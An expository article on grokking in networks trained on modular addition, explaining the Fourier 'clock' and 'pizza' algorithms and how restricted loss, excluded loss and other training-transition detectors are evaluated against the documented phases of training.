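# Testing training transition detectors on grokking in modular arithmetic

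## Modular addition, delayed generalization and what a detector is

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but handles unseen examples correctly only much later. Researchers know it best from small networks that learn modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. A training transition detector is a quantity, computed during training or from checkpoints (saved copies of the network's weights), that should change when a network changes how it works. In most networks nobody knows when the inner workings changed, so nobody can check whether a detector was right. Researchers can check detectors on modular arithmetic because they have worked out what the trained network computes and roughly when that computation took shape.

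### The task and its vocabulary

Addition modulo a number keeps only the remainder after division by that number. Clocks work this way: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 is one full turn of 12 plus 2. Modulo 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 2. All of addition modulo 5 fits into a table of 25 cells, shown here with eight gaps:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
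| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

The 17 visible sums represent a training set, the examples from which a network learns. The eight question marks represent a test set, which shows whether the network has learned the rule or only memorized the examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku in *Grokking*. The task is harder for the network than for a person who knows arithmetic, because the network receives each number as an abstract symbol and the input doesn't indicate that 3 comes after 2. For such a network, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

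A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Here the output is a probability for each possible answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the correct answer gets the highest probability. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over pairs. With 113 possible answers, spreading the probability evenly gives an accuracy below 1% and a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, while putting 99% on the correct answer for every pair gives a loss of about 0.01. Training lowers the loss on the training set through many small changes to the weights, called steps. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

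Loss and accuracy can behave differently in the same run. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) plots both for a network on modular arithmetic that ends training with perfect accuracy but a loss still above zero. Earlier in training, while a network memorizes, test accuracy stays flat, but test loss usually rises because the network puts more probability on wrong answers. Test loss falls only later. A detector study therefore has to specify which curve it uses to define the transition.

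Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, regardless of the data. In its usual form, with a learning rate (which scales the size of each step) of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. A weight would halve in about 690 steps if the training data did nothing to maintain it. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares, so two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5.

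### Grokking as first reported

Power and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, described the effect in January 2022. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team found it after accidentally training a small network far past the usual stopping point. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's science fiction, where "grok" means to understand something fully (Harsha and Nikhil, 2024, course notes *Grokking*).

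The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then fell. Machine learning practitioners commonly stop training once test performance stops improving, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking suggests stopping then may rule out a better solution.

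The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training share of 25–30%, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. On some operations, the networks never generalized within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized their examples, even with 95% of the table. Weight decay helped more than almost anything else the team tried, and cut the data a network needed by more than half compared with most other interventions. The team left it out of the famous division run to show how late generalization can begin.

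### The standard run

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network whose history serves as the reference here. The task is addition modulo 113. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, 30%, or about 3,830, form the training set. The other 8,940 or so are all used for testing, so test accuracy covers every unseen pair and has no sampling error.

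The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in current language models. It represents each symbol as a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads move information between positions in the input, and a layer of 512 hidden units follows. Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs with AdamW, a standard update rule, at learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened from five random starting points, though at different times.

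Every update in this run uses the full training set (the "full batch"), so an epoch and a step are the same thing. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained on half of the pairs modulo 97 in batches of 512, which makes roughly nine steps per epoch. A warning of 1,000 steps in that setting covers only about 110 passes through the data, so it is not equivalent to a warning of 1,000 epochs in the standard run.

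Grokking happens in a fairly narrow range of settings. With the other settings unchanged, Nanda and colleagues saw it when 30–50% of the pairs were in the training set. At 60% or more the network generalized immediately, and at 10% or 20% it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. The network also did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions). The runs in which the network memorizes and never generalizes are useful for testing detectors, because a detector should not fire on them.

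The standard run became a test bed because Nanda and colleagues also reverse-engineered the finished network and divided its training into three phases. The network adds by rotating around a circle. Memorization lasts until about epoch 1,400 and circuit formation until about epoch 9,400, followed by cleanup.

### Why one wants a detector

The practical use of a detector would be in much larger networks. A developer might test a model halfway through training and find that it lacks some dangerous ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, argues that this result offers limited assurance about the finished model if abilities can appear over a short stretch of training. A large transition can appear as a bump in the overall loss, but most transitions are too small to show, so a smooth curve is no evidence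 that nothing happened. Developers could use a quantity sensitive to internal change to decide which checkpoints to examine closely.

Many such quantities are available, but it is hard to know whether to trust them. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) illustrates this difficulty in image classifiers. Its detector tracks how well each layer separates the image classes and marks a transition at any epoch in which some layer's score changes by more than 5% of its starting value. The study did not run a full sweep of other thresholds. Nobody has an independent record of when these classifiers changed how they work, so we cannot directly tell which marked epochs are real transitions and which are ordinary fluctuations.

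Modular addition removes that obstacle, but results from it may not apply to realistic training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Barez and colleagues say that internal measures of progress have been demonstrated most completely in grokking, but that no study has shown its quantitative results to carry over to large-scale language model training. Passing the test on modular addition is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. Failing it is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a detector in a large network if it cannot find a large, well-documented change in a tiny one.

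### Lead, lag, miss and false alarm

A detector leads an event if it changes before the event, lags if it changes after, and misses the event if it shows no distinct change. A false alarm is a signal in a run that never generalizes. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes a detector that divides the distance between classes in the network's internal representation by the spread within them, and signals when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its baseline. In modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, the signal led the rise in test accuracy by 9–73% of the training budget. Golwala reports that the weight norm consistently lagged.

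These verdicts depend on how one turns a curve into a date. Take an invented detector that sits at 1, swells to 5 and sinks back, following the bell curve

D(t) = 1 + 4 · exp(−(t − 11,000)² / (2 · 2,000²)),

where t is the epoch. Suppose that test accuracy jumps at epoch 10,000.

| Rule for dating the change | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D first reaches twice its baseline | about 7,670 | leads by 2,330 epochs |
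| D rises fastest (inflection point) | 9,000 | leads by 1,000 epochs |
| D peaks | 11,000 | lags by 1,000 epochs |
| D first reaches six times its baseline | never | misses |

Applied to one curve from one run, these rules have given every verdict except a false alarm. An observer can check a threshold during training, but can recognize a peak or an inflection point only after the curve has turned, so a peak that precedes the transition may be recognized too late to serve as a warning.

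The event also needs a dating rule, and researchers have not agreed on one. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, date it to the first step at which test accuracy passes 99%. Xu counts a network as having grokked once test accuracy holds at 98% for three evaluations in a row, but dates the event to when accuracy first reaches 90%. A later event date lengthens every lead and shortens every lag, so leads from the two studies are not directly comparable. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, use a more principled method, fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to the accuracy and taking its midpoint, where the slope is steepest. This makes the date less sensitive to noise, and a poor fit indicates that the method does not suit the run.

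A detector's lead time means little without a count of its false alarms, since a rule that signaled at the first step of every run would precede every transition. Real detectors have a milder version of this problem. Xu's measure of curvature in the loss rose 600–1,600 steps before generalization at the main learning rate, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold on operations that the network never learned to generalize. Wang and colleagues report the trade-off between false alarms and missed transitions for their detector, which tracks how poorly a simple linear model describes short stretches of training. With the threshold at five times baseline, it flagged all five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but also 11 of the 12 that did not. At twenty times baseline, false alarms fell to three, but the detector caught only two of the five transitions. Seventeen runs are too few to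 estimate these rates precisely, though one would expect raising any threshold to reduce both false alarms and detections.

### Two standards of comparison

Whether a detector matches the visible test transition and whether it matches the internal phases are separate questions. Barez and colleagues stress that changes in behavior and changes in mechanism need not coincide, and that it remains an open problem which changes in behavior reflect a real change inside the model. In the standard run, the general solution forms gradually while test accuracy hardly moves. A detector that jumped at epoch 5,000 of that run would lead the test transition by about 5,000 epochs and look like an excellent early warning. But it would mark neither boundary of circuit formation, which began 3,600 epochs before the jump and ended 4,400 epochs after it.

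*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) describes the opposite case. It tracks the effective rank of the network's input table, a smooth count of how many independent directions the table uses. The rank settled at its final low value at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy had passed 90%. That is too late to warn of generalization, but it shows that the network's internal representation was still being simplified long after the test curve had gone flat. In one of the small networks, the rank measured at the test transition was three to five times its final value.

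## The algorithm the trained network uses

In the standard run, the trained network adds two numbers by turning each into an angle and adding the angles. The reliability of this account as a reference for testing detectors depends on how strong the evidence for it is and how far it applies to other networks.

### Numbers as angles

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 on several circles, each with 113 evenly spaced ticks numbered from 0. Each circle has its own frequency k. The number x sits at tick kx modulo 113, so consecutive numbers lie k ticks apart. In radians, the angle of x is w_k · x, where w_k = 2πk/113. On every circle, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, and full turns don't change the position, just as multiples of 113 don't change a sum modulo 113.

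The word "frequency" comes from Fourier analysis, which describes a pattern as a sum of regular waves. As x runs from 0 to 112, cos(w_k x) goes through k full waves. Frequencies k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves 56 distinct ones. The network in the standard run relies on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these its key frequencies. For each of them, the calculation has three steps:

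1. The embedding, the table of vectors for the input symbols, supplies the cosine and sine of the two angles α = w_k a and β = w_k b.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, α + β = w_k(a + b):
   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes
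   cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)
   and adds the results for the five frequencies. The total is the candidate's score, or logit, and the highest score gets the highest probability.

The second step is the difficult one because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and most parts of a network only form weighted sums. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it moves by a weight that depends on the inputs. In the standard run, two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two mainly amplify the embedding, so the hidden layer must compute the products at the remaining three frequencies.

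### One sum by hand

Take 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at tick 22, because 14 · 50 = 700 and 700 − 6 · 113 = 22. The number 80 sits at tick 103, which is 10 ticks before zero. The embedding therefore supplies a cosine of 0.3406 and a sine of 0.9402 for 50, and a cosine of 0.8494 and a sine of −0.5278 for 80. The second step gives

cosine: 0.3406 · 0.8494 + 0.9402 · 0.5278 = 0.7855
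sine: 0.9402 · 0.8494 − 0.3406 · 0.5278 = 0.6188

These are the cosine and sine of tick 12, the position of the number 17 (14 · 17 = 238 = 2 · 113 + 12). Candidate 17 therefore scores 0.7855² + 0.6188² = 1.00, the maximum. But candidate 25 is at tick 11 and scores 0.998, so frequency 14 alone barely separates the right answer from one that is off by 8.

Other frequencies remove the ambiguity. At frequency 35, candidate 25 lies almost opposite the right answer and scores −0.990. Candidate 33, which is off by 16, scores high at both 14 and 35 but low at 52. The table weights all five frequencies equally, which simplifies the real network slightly.

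| Candidate | Error | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 12 | −0.997 | −0.207 | −0.608 | −0.969 | −0.990 | −3.77 |
| 33 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, the two that differ from the right answer by 16 score highest, at 2.59. The right answer therefore leads by 2.41, compared with 0.0015 for frequency 14 alone. A network would need very large weights to turn a gap of 0.0015 into a confident answer, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

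### The evidence from the trained network

The first sign of this algorithm was regular waves in the network that a memorized table would not be expected to produce. Nanda and colleagues split the embedding into its Fourier components and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had a non-negligible size, including the five key frequencies. The attention weights, hidden units and final scores were also periodic, but periodicity alone doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

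The matrix that maps the hidden layer to the scores connects 512 hidden units to 113 candidates, so it could use up to 113 independent directions. It uses about 10, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along each of these ten directions, the hidden layer's activations are approximately a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)), which explains 93–98% of the variance across input pairs.

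Individual hidden units fit the account less completely. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explains more than 85% of the variance. Each of these units also contributes only to the part of the scores at its own frequency. For example, the 44 units that work at frequency 14 contribute only to the frequency-14 part. The remaining 79 units have no similarly simple description.

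The strongest evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network's computation and measure the damage. Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten key directions from the hidden layer's output, and the test loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly. Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss. Deleting every Fourier component of the scores except those at the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. That improvement is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the deleted components were not helping on unseen pairs.

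### Weights from a formula

Nanda and colleagues inferred the algorithm from a trained network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, instead wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. The network is simpler: it has no attention, and each unit in its one hidden layer squares its input. A unit at frequency k receives cos A + cos B, where A = w_k a + φ₁ and B = w_k b + φ₂. The offsets φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. Squaring produces the product that the algorithm needs:

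(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum a + b. The unit's output weight for candidate c is cos(w_k c + φ₃), and multiplying the two gives, among other terms,

½ cos(w_k(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ in every unit, the offsets vanish from this term and all the waves peak together at the right answer. The unwanted terms keep their offsets, so they peak in different places and largely cancel when the offsets are random. Adding hidden units improves the cancellation and can bring the test loss arbitrarily close to zero.

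Training produces nearly the same solution. Gromov trained such networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, and in both cases φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. The trained offsets cancelled the unwanted terms better than random offsets did. This supports the Fourier account because it shows that the mechanism is sufficient by itself and that training produces it in a quite different architecture.

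He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, extend the result to the usual ReLU hidden units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Their networks added modulo 23 with 512 hidden units. After training, the researchers replaced the ReLU function with others. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with the unchanged input or its cube. Squaring is therefore a reasonable stand-in for ReLU on this task. They also proved that when squaring units cover all frequencies and their offsets balance out, adding their outputs leaves only a peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the false peaks would be at 100 and 47. He and colleagues compare the process to majority voting because each unit's output is unreliable and only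 the total identifies the answer.

These solutions use every available frequency, while the standard run uses five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced the difference to the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed code for each symbol learn about n/2 frequencies for modulus n. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and they say they don't know why. They proved that a handful is enough. For modulus 113, their bound gives four randomly drawn frequencies at least a 50% chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score.

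### The clock and the pizza

Researchers disagree most about the second step, in which the network combines the two angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the multiplication above the "clock" and report a second method, the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle. For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, the points are at ticks 22 and −10, and their midpoint is 63% of the way from the center to tick 6. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives tick 12, the same result as before. ReLU units can do the doubling without multiplying inputs together, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and absolute values are easy to build from ReLU.

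The pizza has a weakness. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint falls near the center and its direction is hard to read. The scores show this as an extra factor:

clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor in networks trained on addition modulo 59, comparing a transformer with learned attention to one whose attention was fixed and uniform. In the uniform network, the score of the right answer depended on a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. When they reduced its embedding to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles compensate for one another on inputs where a single circle fails. They then trained networks with attention between the two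 extremes. Weak attention led to the pizza algorithm and strong attention to the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved towards stronger attention in wider networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They trained hundreds of networks, also modulo 59, and grouped the hidden units by frequency. In both the supposed clock networks and the pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group, and the points formed the disc that averaging produces. The same was true of two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

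That conclusion is too strong for the standard run, where two attention heads do perform multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of all pairs. With that share, the network of Nanda and colleagues generalizes at once instead of grokking. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some hidden units in the learned-attention networks directly carry a term in a + b, and that Zhong and colleagues' measures still partly separate the two types.

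Other evidence favors the pizza algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that terms in the sum a + b explained only about 17% of the variance in the hidden units. All terms at the key frequencies together explained 92%, so most of the activity consists of separate waves in a and in b. This is expected if the hidden layer does much of the combining of a and b. The standard network may well use a mixture of the two algorithms, which Zhong and colleagues suggest is possible for networks in general.

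The dispute matters more for some detectors than for others. Averaged over all pairs, the pizza algorithm's extra factor is about 0.64, so its scores still contain a substantial cos(w_k(a + b − c)) wave. Detectors that measure the key frequencies in the scores, such as restricted and excluded loss, should therefore respond to either algorithm, but detectors that measure the shape or dimension of the hidden layer may give different readings for the two.

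Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was 6–12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or along looping figures called Lissajous curves. These curves are built from sine waves, so a network without a clearly circular embedding could still use a Fourier method, but Zhong and colleagues left these networks unexplained. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Fourier algorithm in all of their networks that were trained with weight decay and generalized.

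### Attempts at a common description

McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks follow one template, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows the answer to candidates that lie close together on its circle. In the worked sum, frequency 14 leaves 17, 25 and a few others, and frequency 35 eliminates 25. For the modulus 66, which has factors, the networks used frequencies that share a factor with it more often than others, as expected if they approximate the theorem. The template covers both the clock and the pizza, so it doesn't determine which of them a particular network uses.

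Chughtai and colleagues generalized the Fourier algorithm from addition to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrix for x is a rotation by the angle w_k x, so each frequency corresponds to one representation. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c, and scores c by the sum of the diagonal entries. For modular addition, that sum is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the algorithm reduces to the Fourier algorithm.

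Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, using the same four kinds of evidence as Nanda and colleagues. But McCracken and colleagues point to later work by Stander and colleagues, who analyzed networks trained in the same way on rearrangements and found a different mechanism that relies on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Good fits and successful ablations can therefore support an account that other researchers later reject. The evidence for the account of addition is stronger, because Gromov's exact solution supports it independently and the rival descriptions all keep waves of a few specific frequencies.

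### What changes from seed to seed

A seed fixes the random starting weights. Nanda and colleagues repeated the standard run with four other seeds, and each network settled on different frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Standard run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The five runs share the same method, but no frequency appears in more than two of them. In each of the four repeats, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. The number of key frequencies varied more when the training setup changed. One network trained on 80% of the pairs used only two, and networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, used eight or nine. The formula cos(w_k(a + b − c)) explained 64% of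 the variance in the scores of the network trained on 80% of the pairs and 71–74% in the dropout networks, compared with 95% in the standard run.

He et al. propose that the variation comes from a competition between frequencies within each hidden unit. Every unit starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and the one that starts out large, with its input and output offsets already close to the required relation, grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. Their proof covers a simplified case, with small starting weights and the full addition table as training data. If something similar happens in the standard run, the starting weights largely determine the key frequencies, but an observer who hasn't worked out the result of the competition can identify them only from the finished network.

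### Why the final algorithm has no date

Researchers who know the algorithm can search earlier checkpoints for its parts, but a part can be present with little effect on the output. The embedding in the standard run contains a sixth frequency that later layers hardly use. Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles in their pizza network that were still visible in the embedding at the end of training but gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. A detector that measured only the embedding would count these as parts of the algorithm.

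The parts can also appear at very different times in training. In a network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on rearrangements of five objects, one of the two representations used to compute the final scores appeared around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000.

Researchers who agree on the Fourier solution describe differently how it develops during training. He et al. divide grokking into memorization and two stages of generalization. In their network, the weight norm was still growing during the first generalization stage, whereas in the standard run the sum of squared weights was already falling during circuit formation.

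## Restricted and excluded loss, and how the three phases were dated

Ablations of the finished network showed which part of its output does the adding. Nanda and colleagues dated the three phases by repeating those ablations on earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key-frequency part of the output, and excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they delete that part.

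### Computing the two losses

At any checkpoint, the network scores each of the 113 candidate answers for each of the 12,769 input pairs (*a*, *b*). One candidate's scores form a square table, with *a* along one side and *b* along the other. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a weighted sum of products, each a wave in *a* multiplied by a wave in *b*. Each input has 113 waves, made up of a constant plus a cosine and a sine for each of the 56 frequencies. The 113 × 113 products are exactly enough to reproduce any such table.

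For each key frequency k, the algorithm needs only four products to compute the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). They are the cosine and sine waves in a, each multiplied by the cosine and sine waves in b.

The five key frequencies of the standard run therefore account for 20 products out of 12,769. The procedure at each checkpoint is:

1. Compute the scores for all input pairs and transform each candidate's table.
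2. For restricted loss, keep the constant and the 20 key products and set everything else to zero. For excluded loss, delete the key frequencies and keep everything else.
3. Convert the result back into scores and compute the loss. Excluded loss covers only the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues don't tie restricted loss to the training pairs, and they compare it with test loss.

Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread over nearly all the products. Deleting 20 products, or 0.16% of them, should hardly damage the memorized answers, but it removes the Fourier algorithm entirely. The deletion would reveal little on unseen pairs, because memorized answers don't help there and the loss would be high with or without it.

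An invented network illustrates how the losses are related. Its Fourier part adds G to the score of the right answer on every pair. Its memorized part adds M to the score of the right answer on training pairs, but to the score of some wrong answer on unseen pairs. All other scores are zero. Restricted loss therefore depends only on G, and excluded loss only on M. After memorization, M falls and G rises during training, while their sum stays at 16.

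| G | M | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 4.73 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.56 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.00001 | 1.12 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.00001 | 4.73 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The exchange is not visible in the training loss. Test loss stays worse than guessing until G comes within about five of M, because the memorized part still raises a wrong answer above the right one. Restricted loss falls earlier because it excludes that interference.

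Excluded loss grows about 150-fold between the second and third rows, but only to 0.002. This turn is obvious on a logarithmic scale but would go unnoticed on a linear scale. Dating the change by the minimum of excluded loss would give an early warning, whereas waiting for excluded loss to pass 1 would delay the signal until after test loss had fallen to about 0.001.

### Sparsity in the weights

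Nanda and colleagues also tracked a measure that needs no ablation. The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality, describes how unevenly a total is shared out. They applied it to the norms of the Fourier components of two matrices, the embedding and the map from the hidden layer to the scores. For n norms sorted from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ,

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ).

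The coefficient is 0 if all norms are equal and approaches 1 if a single norm makes up the whole total. If five of 56 frequencies had equal norms and the rest had norm zero, it would be 1 − 5/56 ≈ 0.91. A high value means that the matrix is sparse in the Fourier basis, with most of the total in a few frequencies.

### The standard run, phase by phase

Nanda and colleagues divided the standard run at epochs 1,400, 9,400 and 14,000, with a stable phase after the last date.

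| Curve | Memorization (to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling, after a bend |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

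During memorization, excluded loss falls together with training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the frequencies it will later depend on. From epoch 1,400, deleting those frequencies increasingly raises the loss on the training pairs. The network has already memorized these pairs, but it is switching to the Fourier algorithm to answer them. Training and test loss stay nearly flat for another 8,000 epochs.

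Three further curves support this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies and measured accuracy instead of loss, the network was more accurate than with its full output, well before training had removed the interfering terms. They also fitted the scores at each checkpoint with the five waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)) and found that the size of each wave grew smoothly. When they deleted the key frequencies one at a time, they saw the same gradual change from memorizing to generalizing.

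Restricted loss bent at about the time test loss started to fall. Restricted loss kept falling after epoch 9,400, so the key-frequency part of the output was still improving while the network generalized. If the circuit had been complete by that epoch and cleanup had only removed memorized answers, restricted loss should have leveled off. "Circuit formation" therefore refers to the period when the circuit becomes the basis of the network's answers on the training set, and the circuit keeps growing afterwards.

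Excluded loss leads the test transition by about 8,000 epochs if excluded loss is dated by its minimum. Restricted loss also leads, but it declines gradually, so the size of its lead depends on how one dates the start of the decline. The Gini coefficient rises mostly during the transition, so it gives little warning, but it marks cleanup clearly. The sum of squared weights declines at different rates in different phases, and Nanda and colleagues used it alongside the other curves.

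Excluded loss gives 8,000 epochs of warning, but so does training loss, which levels off as the network finishes memorizing, at the same epoch that excluded loss starts to rise. Excluded loss is therefore more useful than training loss only if it separates runs that will generalize from runs that won't. In a run without weight decay, which never generalized, excluded loss did not rise.

### Four more seeds

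Four repeats of the standard run with other seeds produced curves of similar shape, which Nanda and colleagues divided into the same phases. Memorization ended near epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs. Grokking typically took 5,000 to 10,000 epochs at this weight decay.

A researcher who tests a detector on a new seed therefore can't reuse the dates 9,400 and 14,000 and has to date the phases again. The variation also limits what excluded loss can forecast. Nanda and colleagues plotted restricted loss and the Gini coefficient for the four extra seeds, but not excluded loss. If excluded loss also starts to rise at the end of memorization in those runs, it does so at the same epoch whether the run groks early or late. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not predict when the transition will happen.

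The phases also depend on the setup. With modulus 109, networks behaved as in the standard run. With modulus 53, they never generalized until Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. This may be because a table of only 2,809 pairs is easy to memorize. With modulus 401, Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking. Networks trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs generalized at once, and those trained on 5% or 10% never did. In two-layer transformers, excluded loss again changed fairly smoothly before grokking in the one seed they plotted, but these runs had sudden spikes in the loss that make the curves harder to divide into phases.

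### Boundaries drawn from the curves themselves

Nanda and colleagues give no numerical rule for placing the phase boundaries. They looked for the points where curves change direction, and those curves include excluded loss, restricted loss, the Gini coefficient and the sum of squared weights. Saying that excluded loss starts to rise when circuit formation begins therefore nearly repeats a definition. For the same reason, agreement with the phases is little evidence that any of these four quantities is a good transition detector.

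The lead over the test transition is not circular in this way, because test loss involves no ablation and no knowledge of the algorithm. The problem also does not affect a detector that was not used to set the boundaries, such as one based on the curvature of the loss. If such a detector agreed with epoch 1,400 or 9,400, that would be real evidence, although the precision of those dates would remain uncertain.

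Dating the parts of the circuit separately is a way to check the phase boundaries. Chughtai and colleagues did this for their network trained on rearrangements of five objects, where they found memorization up to about epoch 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000 and cleanup until 120,000. The network's two representations appeared around epochs 250 and 50,000, the first during memorization and the second during circuit formation, so neither appeared at a phase boundary. Each appeared at roughly the same time in the embeddings, the hidden layer and the output weights, which makes these dates more trustworthy than dates taken from a single curve.

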